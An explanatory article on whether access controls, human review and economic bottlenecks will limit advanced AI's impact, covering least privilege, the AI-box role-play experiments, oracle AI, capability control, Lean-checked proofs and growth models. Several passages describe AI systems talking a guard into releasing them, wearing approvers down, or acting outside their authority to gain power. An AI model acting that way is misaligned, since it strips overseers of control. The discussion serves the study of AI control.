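# Will trust and access controls limit the impact of advanced AI?

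## What the dispute is about

Organisations use access controls to limit which staff and software can open files, spend money or change live systems. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether these controls will also limit the effects of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). The question became practical with AI agents, which do more than produce text. They choose and carry out steps using tools, such as running a program, sending an email or paying a bill.

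One side holds that AI, however capable, will have only as much impact as people allow. People decide what it can access and check what it produces, and they have long experience of getting useful work from colleagues they do not fully trust. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, advises against ceding much power to AI agents in the first place. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which classes AI with electricity and the internet as "normal technology", uses economic history to reach a similar conclusion, that people and organisations can stay in control without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

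The other side answers that such limits last only while people keep applying them, and that AI gives people reasons to stop. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and several colleagues warned in 2024, in a passage quoted in an Understanding AI article, that once AI systems are faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals who do. A reader's reply to the article adds that a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) holds only a system that cannot hack its way out, and that human approval protects only against a system that cannot win the approver over. A system might do that just by submitting good plans so reliably that the approver stops checking them carefully.

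The two sides disagree less about whether AI will keep improving than about what follows if it does. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but much of its optimism about control depends on the premise that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. It does not cover military AI. Understanding AI also sets aside the scenario in which one system rapidly improves itself past everyone else, because its writer does not believe in it, and treats engineered viruses as a separate and more serious worry. The dispute is therefore limited to AI that gains influence mainly through the work people give it.

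### From capability to effect

A hypothetical firm employs an accounts clerk to prepare payments to suppliers of up to $5,000 each. The bank releases a payment only after a finance manager adds a second signature. The firm then gives the clerk's job to an AI agent, with the same payment limit and the same second signature.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do if nothing stops it. Both the agent and the clerk may well be able to work out how to send the firm's whole balance abroad. *Authority* is what someone has permitted a person or system to do, which here is only to prepare small payments. *Trust* is the willingness to grant authority without checking each action. The firm has given the agent and the clerk some authority but very little trust, since the manager looks at every payment. If the manager later lets bills under $500 through unsigned, trust has grown, though capability may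 not have changed. *Impact* is the change an AI system causes in the world, such as a supplier being paid or an account being emptied.

*Access control* means rules that determine which resources a user or program can reach and that are enforced outside that user or program. A file server that refuses the agent's login is an access control, but a written instruction telling the agent to stay away from the payroll file is not, because the agent can ignore it. A *gate*, such as the second signature, is a point at which an output or action stops, or waits for approval, before it takes effect.

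An AI system has some capability, people who have seen that capability grant it some authority, the system acts, and some of its actions take effect. Those who expect AI's influence to stay bounded expect limits at two of these steps. People can decline to grant authority, however impressive the system is. Where they do grant it, access controls can still block the system's actions, and the slowness of the physical world can delay their effects.

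Their opponents expect both links to weaken, as competition pushes firms to give agents more authority and the volume of work wears reviewers down until they no longer block anything. They also argue that an agent may act outside its authority, doing what it is capable of without permission.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a shorter chain, from capability to power to loss of control, where power means the ability to modify one's environment. It says that people who worry about superintelligence have given up on keeping very capable systems from becoming powerful and focus instead on alignment, which here means getting a powerful system not to act against human interests. The essay recommends focusing on the first step, from capability to power. Power in this sense differs from authority, because an agent that steals the manager's password gains power that nobody granted.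 One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how often capable systems can gain power without permission.

### How organisations bound people

The rule that comes up most often in this debate is *least privilege*, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. For example, a new employee's key opens one office, not the whole corridor. The classic statement in computing is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on how to keep people who share a computer from reading or altering one another's information. They listed least privilege among eight design principles, arguing that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse arises.

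The idea is slightly older than the tutorial. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an informal working note about an early shared operating system, Saltzer (1973) credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency and applied it only to programs. By 1974 Saltzer had extended it to "every privileged user", as quoted in a set of slides by Seamons (2017), and the 1975 version covers every user. The borrowing between software and staff rules has therefore gone both ways, since the tutorial compares the principle to the military's need-to-know rule.

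Saltzer and Schroeder did not suppose that the walls would hold. Penetration exercises on many different general-purpose systems, they reported, had all shown that users could write programs to get at information they had no right to. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered the eight principles as a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. (They also used "capability" in a different sense, for an unforgeable digital ticket that proves its holder may use some object. Security engineers still use it that way.)

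*Separation of duties* means splitting a task so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, a clerk prepares a document and a manager signs it. The 1975 tutorial describes a counterpart for machines, a lock that needs two keys kept apart, and gives bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons as examples. Accountants tend to call the practice "segregation of duties", and it appears under that name among the control activities in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies.

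Of the remaining methods, a spending limit caps the loss from any single action. A person can also review an action, either before it happens (approval) or afterwards (audit). Dismissal and prosecution work mostly by deterring people who fear losing their jobs or being taken to court.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), gives some figures on how well these measures work on people. It analysed 2,402 workplace frauds that certified examiners had investigated. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, far more than any other method. Examiners blamed a lack of controls for a third of the cases and the overriding of existing controls for another 19%. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Of those referrals, 72% ended in a conviction,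 so roughly four in ten of the frauds found led to one.

Separation of duties can fail if the two people agree to cheat together. About half of the fraud cases in ACFE's data involved more than one perpetrator. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more people acted together. ACFE suggests that groups find it easier to get past controls.

The median loss from fraud also rises with the perpetrator's rank, from $50,000 for ordinary employees to $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. This is roughly what one would expect if the size of the loss depends on authority rather than cunning. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of authority, because executives differ from ordinary employees in other ways too. For example, their frauds took nearly three times as long to detect.

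These figures also can't give a success rate, because they cover only frauds that someone caught. They leave out thefts that a second signature deterred and frauds that are still running. The examiners' estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud is a professional guess. The data do support the modest conclusion that controls on people miss some fraud, sometimes for a long time, and that organisations go on employing people anyway. Median losses were 50% lower at firms with surprise audits than at firms without them, and 53% lower at firms that proactively monitored their data, though firms that take these measures may be more careful in general.

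### Three things "exponential" can describe

A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling over equal periods. People who call AI's growth exponential may be referring to any of three quantities: what AI systems can do, how many actions they take, or how much they change in the world. AI systems can become more capable without changing more in the world, as the clerk's post shows.

Suppose the firm receives 50 bills a day and the clerk gets one of them wrong. Replacing the clerk with an agent that makes no mistakes would give the firm one more correct payment a day. Doubling the agent's capability after that would add nothing to the gain from paying these bills, because all 50 are already paid correctly.

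Now let the number of actions grow instead. Write *L* for the payment limit, *n* for the payments prepared each day and *r* for the number the manager can properly check. Then

money released per day ≤ *L* × min(*n*, *r*).

With *L* at $5,000 and *r* at 80 (six minutes each over an eight-hour day), at most $400,000 can leave the firm each day. The clerk's 50 payments come to at most $250,000. An agent whose output doubles ten times prepares 51,200 payments a day, but the ceiling is still $400,000. The manager has become the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process however fast the others become.

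The same arithmetic shows that the ceiling depends on how long the manager spends on each payment. If the manager stops reading and signs everything, each payment gets a little over half a second and the ceiling rises to $256 million, without any change in the rules. The ceiling also applies only to payments. If the job includes permission to email suppliers and the emails need no approval, tens of thousands can go out by lunchtime. The inequality also limits how much money moves but does not ensure that it goes to the right people.

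The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives two real examples of one quantity outpacing another. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, while it is unclear whether new central ideas are displacing old ones at anything like that rate. The essay cites an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. The other example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around it. The electricity example is good evidence that effects can lag far behind a technology, but weaker evidence for a lasting limit, since the factories did eventually change.

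### The clerk and the agent compared

Many of the controls on the clerk work unchanged on the agent. The bank's software rejects a payment of $5,001 whoever prepared it, and the manager's signature is just as necessary. The firm can restrict either login, record what each one does, and withdraw access if something goes wrong. Least privilege may even be easier to apply to the agent. A person does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them, whereas a firm can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and, as Understanding AI suggests, give that copy only the files the task requires.

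Speed is the most obvious difference. The clerk's slowness protected the firm, although nobody had written it down as a control, because at 50 payments a day the manager had time to read them. Both sides see the problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that requiring a person to approve every action tends to end either with that person approving actions without checking them or with a less safe competitor winning. It favors monitoring, audits and automatic circuit breakers instead. Here, a circuit breaker might freeze the account once the day's payments pass a set total.

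A firm that wants twice as many clerks has to hire them, but it may be able to double its agents in a minute by copying them. A limit of $5,000 per payment, or even per agent, does little to restrict the total when there are a hundred agents. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives permissions a "principal" and described it as the unit of accountability. A clerk is clearly one principal, but the firm has to decide whether each copy of an agent is a principal with its own allowance or whether all the copies share one. Copies also complicate the second signature. If the manager hands the checking to another copy of the same model, the second signature may add no independent judgement, because both copies can have the same blind spot even without colluding.

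The last difference is fear of punishment. The clerk risks losing a salary and a reputation, and possibly going to prison. The agent has none of these to lose, and when it misbehaves the firm deletes the copy and starts another. Any remaining deterrence has to act on the manager, the firm or the company that sold the agent. Some of the usual warning signs also disappear. In 84% of ACFE's cases the perpetrator had shown at least one behavioural red flag, most often living beyond their means, which an agent can't do. However, the firm can monitor an agent more completely than it could any clerk by recording every command the agent runs, provided that somebody or something reads the record.

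## To 2014: machines that only answer questions

The worry behind proposals to restrict very capable machines goes back to a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence often omit the condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

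Good's condition is strange because it makes the machine the source of advice on its own control. People would still have to judge whether that advice was any good. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had emphasized motives instead, writing that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Neither passage considers limiting what the machine can access. The 1965 argument also skips from designing a better machine to having one, although someone would still have to supply the factory and the electricity. Later writers proposed controlling access at roughly that stage.

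### The box and the oracle

The simplest proposal was to run the machine on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to the people in charge, until they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued against this idea in an invented dialogue. When one speaker proposes the sealed box, the other replies that it might hold a machine less intelligent than people, but that a far more intelligent one would make its keeper want to let it out. On this view, the quality of the seal hardly matters, because a person can open it.

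Yudkowsky tested the claim by role play. One person typed as the AI and another acted as the guard, who had to keep listening for at least two hours. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists the first two trials. *AI Boxing*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, lists five by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, with mixed results. We can't estimate from these games how often a real guard would give way, because a person played the AI, the guards in Yudkowsky's trials had approached him themselves, and he kept the transcripts secret. The games do count against the claim that nobody could ever be talked into releasing the AI, since one failure would refute it.

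An *oracle* is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle is meant to stay confined permanently, and its answers are the reason for having it. Yudkowsky objected to this idea too, arguing in *Dreams of Friendliness* that keeping a process inside firm boundaries works much better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than one's own. He thought a powerful system that did not share people's values would remain dangerous even if it only "wants to answer questions".

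In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at the human level, and they reviewed ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, that went beyond it. Besides physical confinement, they considered which questions are safe to ask, how to measure the accuracy of the answers, and "utility indifference", which means designing a system's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some chosen event. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

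Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted the proposals into two groups. *Capability control* tries to limit what a system can do, for example by confining it, deliberately making it less able, or installing tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious. *Motivation selection* tries to shape the system's goals. For the accounts clerk, the payment limit and the second signature are capability control, and hiring an honest clerk is motivation selection. The term "capability control" is a little misleading, because confinement restricts a system's access without reducing its capability.

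Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary and supplementary measure at best. He argued that unless people meant to keep a superintelligent system locked up forever, they would eventually have to get its motives right. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay conflicts with his ranking of motives above capability control, because it calls for work on keeping capable systems from gaining power.

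### Advice without authority

Suppose the firm takes away the accounts agent's access to payments and lets it only recommend which bills to pay. The manager reads each recommendation and makes the payment by hand. If the manager pays whatever the agent recommends, the same money goes to the same places as before. An adviser's impact depends on how far people act on its advice, so the effectiveness of this restriction depends on the manager's judgement.

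Suppose the manager receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and 10 are bad. A manager who can recognise nine of the bad ones, and never mistakes a sound one for a bad one, lets through 90 sound payments and 1 bad one. A manager who can't tell them apart can still block nine of the ten bad ones on average, but only by rejecting 90% of all recommendations. That lets through 9 sound payments and 1 bad one, the same proportion as before, so being stricter has reduced the harm and the benefit equally.

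People often use advisers whom they can't fully assess. They ask for reasons, get a second opinion, or try the advice on something small first. If an adviser's recommended suppliers have delivered for a year, a manager has a decent reason to follow the next recommendation about suppliers. Such evidence is much weaker for a new kind of decision or one that can't be reversed. Asking for reasons can also backfire if the adviser is better at persuading than at being right, and researchers have since measured how persuasive AI systems are. Bostrom raised a different problem: an oracle could make whoever controls it extremely powerful. Good judgement wouldn't prevent misuse, because a user with bad aims would choose the answers that nobody else wants acted upon.

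People can rely less on the reader if they restrict the machine's answers. If it may only choose among ten answers that people wrote, they can examine all ten beforehand, and the worst it can do is choose the worst one. Such a machine could tell a doctor which of ten known drugs to try, but it could not propose a new one, which is probably what people would want a superhuman chemist for. A machine allowed to write a page of free text could propose a new drug, but there are far too many possible pages for anyone to examine in advance.

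Other restrictions also make a system less useful. A system with no internet connection works from old information, and one whose answers must all wait a week for a committee is no help in an emergency. These drawbacks don't show that confinement fails, and the firm may be right to accept the drawbacks of requiring a second signature. But the more capable the system is, the more its owners give up by confining it, so the temptation to loosen the limits grows along with the need for them.

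### When checking is easier than producing

The reader's judgement matters much less when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are right, whether a friend or an enemy supplied them.

Mathematical proofs can work this way, but not as mathematicians usually write them. A written proof skips steps that the author expects an expert to fill in. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A *formal* proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean, in pieces so basic that a computer can check each one. The idea, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, is to take expertise and persuasion out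 of checking proofs. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. Unless the checker has a bug, it will reject an invalid step however persuasively it is presented, so readers can accept the proof without trusting its author.

A business strategy has no such checker. Suppose an AI system advises a retailer to close its shops and sell only online. The manager can check the arithmetic and look up the rents, but whether the advice is good depends on what customers and rivals do over the next five years. Even then, nobody will see what would have happened if the shops had stayed open. A manager who can't judge the plan at the start has to trust the adviser or turn the plan down. Plenty of work lies between these two cases. Tests on a computer program catch mistakes only in the situations someone thought to try, and a clinical trial is a good check on a drug but may take longer than designing it.

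### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians both checked and unchecked work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, nearly all of them from a model it had not released. OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimated that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

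Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's own figure that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. That would be about 156 of the 372. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Some did, and within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised fourteen more, in some cases by repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics research. But the sign error shows how unchecked advice can do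 damage even when the adviser has no authority, since two other papers already relied on it when OpenAI published them.

Mathematicians had to rely on judgement and trust to assess the manuscripts without formal proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reported. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and thought he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who could not make sense of a manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Experts choose what to read partly by who wrote it, and a model that can write hundreds of papers at once forces them to be more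 selective. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

The formal proofs also needed human checking, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Someone has to check that the statement faithfully represents the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading a proof, so using Lean still saves a great deal of effort. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system for translating papers into Lean that reduces the effort further. The system lists each assumption of the formal theorem beside the matching phrase in the paper, so the author can confirm them one by one without reading the Lean proof. If a model wrote the paper, someone else has to confirm them.

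A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which equals −1 at *x* = 0 when the correct value is 1. When they asked for that argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the Lean check didn't reveal the mistake in the original argument.

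They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one step the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's intermediate steps.

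Formal checking has become much faster. In early September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and by 9 November its researchers said that the same job took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. Formal checking can also be stricter than the human review it supplements. The startup Axiom Math reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising another enormous proof. Mathematics is therefore a case in which people can accept work from a system that they don't trust and whose reasoning they may not follow. It is also about the most favourable case, and even there some results still have to wait for people to check them. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but it held back the 1,147-page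 proof. A committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reported.

### From answers to actions

Much of the debate about oracles was about whether developers could confine a very capable system, and assumed that they would want to. From 2023, developers instead connected their models to tools and the internet as a product feature. In March of that year, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, for instance to order groceries. Customers wanted models to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and the models had not persuaded anyone to give them this access. Over the next few years, customers gave AI agents varying amounts of authority over their files, software and money.

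## 2016 to 2022: how slow human steps limit a fast process

An AI system with tools and permission to use them may still change less than its speed suggests, because most work has several steps and people keep some of them. Suppose a contract takes a law firm 100 hours: associates spend 90 on research and drafting, and a partner spends 10 negotiating with the other side and reading the final text. An AI system then does the associates' work 100 times faster, in 54 minutes. The partner still needs 10 hours, so the contract takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster than before.

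Write *h* for the share of the original time that must stay human and *s* for the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Then

total speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*, which is 10 for this firm. Even a system a million times faster than the associates would save less than another hour per contract. The firm would gain more by giving half of the partner's work to the original system, raising the speed-up to nearly 17. With *h* at 1%, the limit is 100, but a system 100 times faster than people would produce a speed-up of only about 50.

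Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors. It assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the firm keeps making the same product. If drafts are nearly free, the firm might order ten and choose the best, which could improve the contract but would also give the partner more to read. The partner's 10 hours were a tenth of the old total and are 92% of the new one, so anyone trying to save more time will start with those hours.

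### When AI can't replace the scarce input

In 1967 the economist William Baumol made the related observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), while the share of slower ones, perhaps including many services, grows. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this "cost disease" to AI, arguing that economic growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

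The size of the effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily producers can use more of one input in place of another. Take an economy with two inputs, AI work *A* and human work *H*, that matter equally. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*H*).

With both inputs at 1, the economy's output is 1. Ten times as much AI work raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. With unlimited AI work, the first term falls to zero and output only doubles, to 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, this formula is the same as the law firm's with *h* at 50%.

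Other elasticities give very different answers. The general formula raises each input to the power (*e* − 1)/*e*, where *e* is the elasticity, averages the two results and raises that average to the power *e*/(*e* − 1). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of *A* × *H*. The table shows output when human work stays at 1.

| Elasticity | AI work × 10 | AI work × 100 | Unlimited AI work |
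|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

The bottleneck argument therefore holds only if the elasticity is below 1, and the history of computing gives some support for that. Aghion and colleagues estimate that machine computation has become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) makes the same point about individuals, who have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. However, those computers left many tasks to people, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if machines took over most of those tasks.

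Aghion and colleagues did consider that possibility. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, yet growth settles at a steady rate and labour still earns around two-thirds of all income, because the tasks left to people are essential and expensive. Growth continues partly because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machine work is so plentiful that it no longer limits anything. Halving the human share of tasks then quadruples output, since half as many tasks hold production back and each has twice as many workers. (In the law firm's formula, halving *h* only doubles the ceiling, because the formula leaves the associates idle.)

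If machines take over every task, the constraint disappears. Growth in the model then accelerates without limit, and if machines also do all the research, income can become infinite within a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would become very fast until something outside the model stopped it. Aghion and colleagues suggest what might stop it. Good ideas may become harder to find, and AI could be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond". The laws of thermodynamics also prevent power plants from becoming much more efficient, however well they are designed.

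They also argued that at an elasticity of exactly 1, growth can explode before machines have taken over everything. Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Phil Trammell with a correct proof.

### What Jones and Tonetti estimated

Chad Jones later worked with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford, to quantify the argument. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they call the tasks that hold production back "weak links" and use an elasticity of 0.3 for most of their results. They warn in the March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

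In their model, if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*) raised to the power *e*/(1 − *e*), where *c* is those tasks' share of GDP and *e* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to GDP at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1% at 0.3.

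For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, they get a gain of 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 (the formula gives nearly 19%). At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples, so uncertainty about the elasticity makes the gain very uncertain. The calculation also leaves out most of what people hope for from automated thinking, such as better machines for the physical work that remains.

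Their second exercise looks back at the US private business sector. They ask how much total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and equipment do not explain) would have grown from 1950 to 2023 if firms had kept improving their machines but had never given them new tasks. At least 87% of the growth would have disappeared. On these numbers, productivity grew mostly because machines took over tasks from people, and much less because machines improved at tasks they already did.

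The 87% is a rough figure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, and call this step a "heroic measurement". The estimate falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave that February, put automation's contribution to past economic growth at "around half", though that may be a share of a different total.

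They then simulate the future with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business, yearly growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

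In a variant of each simulation, machines never take over 3% of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks. In the slower simulation, however, this economy looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything. If the model is roughly right, people won't be able to tell from growth figures within a working lifetime whether some tasks will always be left to humans.

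### A ceiling that moves

People on both sides of the dispute can accept this arithmetic. The speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, but that ceiling rises as *h* falls. If the law firm halves the partner's share every two years, its ceiling rises from 10 to 160 in eight years. The firm's speed can keep doubling even though a human step limits it at every moment.

Some steps still need a person because machines can't do them yet. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people will probably still be running kindergarten classes and helping confused dementia patients at night. Other steps remain human because somebody has reserved them for a person, as the accounts firm did with its second signature. A machine could produce that signature today, but only the firm or the bank can decide to remove the person.

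Jones and Tonetti's model covers the first reason much better than the second, because firms in the model give a task to a machine as soon as that becomes cheaper, and nobody refuses out of distrust. A law that permanently reserved some essential tasks for people would resemble the variant in which people always do 3% of tasks. If each firm can instead choose whether to reserve those tasks, the limit is much weaker. As everything else speeds up, the reserved tasks cause a larger share of the delay, and a firm that stops reserving them finishes before its rivals.

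Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. In an earlier essay, Coey (2025) had argued that production methods can change, because people have a strong incentive to find a substitute for a scarce and expensive service. For example, a retailer might find that its customers accept standard terms, in which case it would no longer need a negotiated contract and the speed-up formula, though correct, would no longer be relevant.

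Others accept the bottlenecks but expect machines to take over tasks much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It gives 13% as the figure for Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, though the March draft has 9.6%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that there would be room for massive temporary gains even if large areas of work stayed closed to AI. For example, a lasting human share of 5% would still allow the law firm a 20-fold speed-up, an enormous change even without further gains.

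It is too early to tell whether any of these forecasts is wrong. They differ mainly in how fast tasks pass from people to machines, and that speed is an input to the formulas.

The ceiling also applies only to useful output, because useful output needs every step to go right. In the working-paper version of his essay, Jones points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because breaking one link can do great harm. His example is a bad actor using an AI system with superhuman software engineering skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The accounts firm needs a correct bill, a careful manager and a working bank to pay a supplier, but a thief may need only one of them to fail.

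### Electric motors in old factories

Factories were slow to benefit from electric power, largely because of how older ones were laid out. A steam-powered factory usually ran on one large engine, and belts carried its power to machines that all ran at the same speed. A popular account from History News Network describes how owners stacked their factories on many floors around the engine. When owners bought electric motors, they first used them to drive the old system. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the machines to suit the work, according to AcaWiki's *The dynamo and the computer*.

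That page summarises an argument by the economic historian Paul David, who compared the electric motor with the computer. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), factories moved from shafts and belts to separate motors between 1880 and 1930. Devine found that electricity saved energy, but its greater benefit was that factories could produce more with the same labour and equipment.

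If the law firm has an AI system draft each contract but the partner still reads every page, it resembles an early electric factory. It could instead have the partner approve a set of standard clauses once and then read only the exceptions. The partner would still decide what the firm may sign, but one decision would cover hundreds of contracts. The firm would also have to trust the system to recognise exceptions. Reorganising work around AI may often involve this kind of trust, which replacing a steam engine did not.

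The history of electrification is little help in predicting how long AI's effects will be delayed. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation even of the American productivity surge of the 1920s, and contrast the United States with Britain. So a 40-year lag isn't a general property of important inventions.

The lag may be shorter this time, because offices already have computers and network connections, and an AI system can help to redesign the work, which an electric motor couldn't do. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. But a hospital may find it easier to install new software than to change its rules about who can prescribe a drug.

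### Grace's objections

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, brought limits on AI's influence into a debate that was mostly about catastrophe. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that AI systems more capable than any person would probably take control from humanity or destroy it. One gap is the assumption that people became powerful through individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he has knowledge, equipment and institutions that other people built up.

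An AI system as clever as a genius would therefore need access to society to achieve much, and people might not grant it. They could refuse to let it own property, vote or hold a position of authority, and they could pay its owner for its work. We should not expect even a system somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society at research. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

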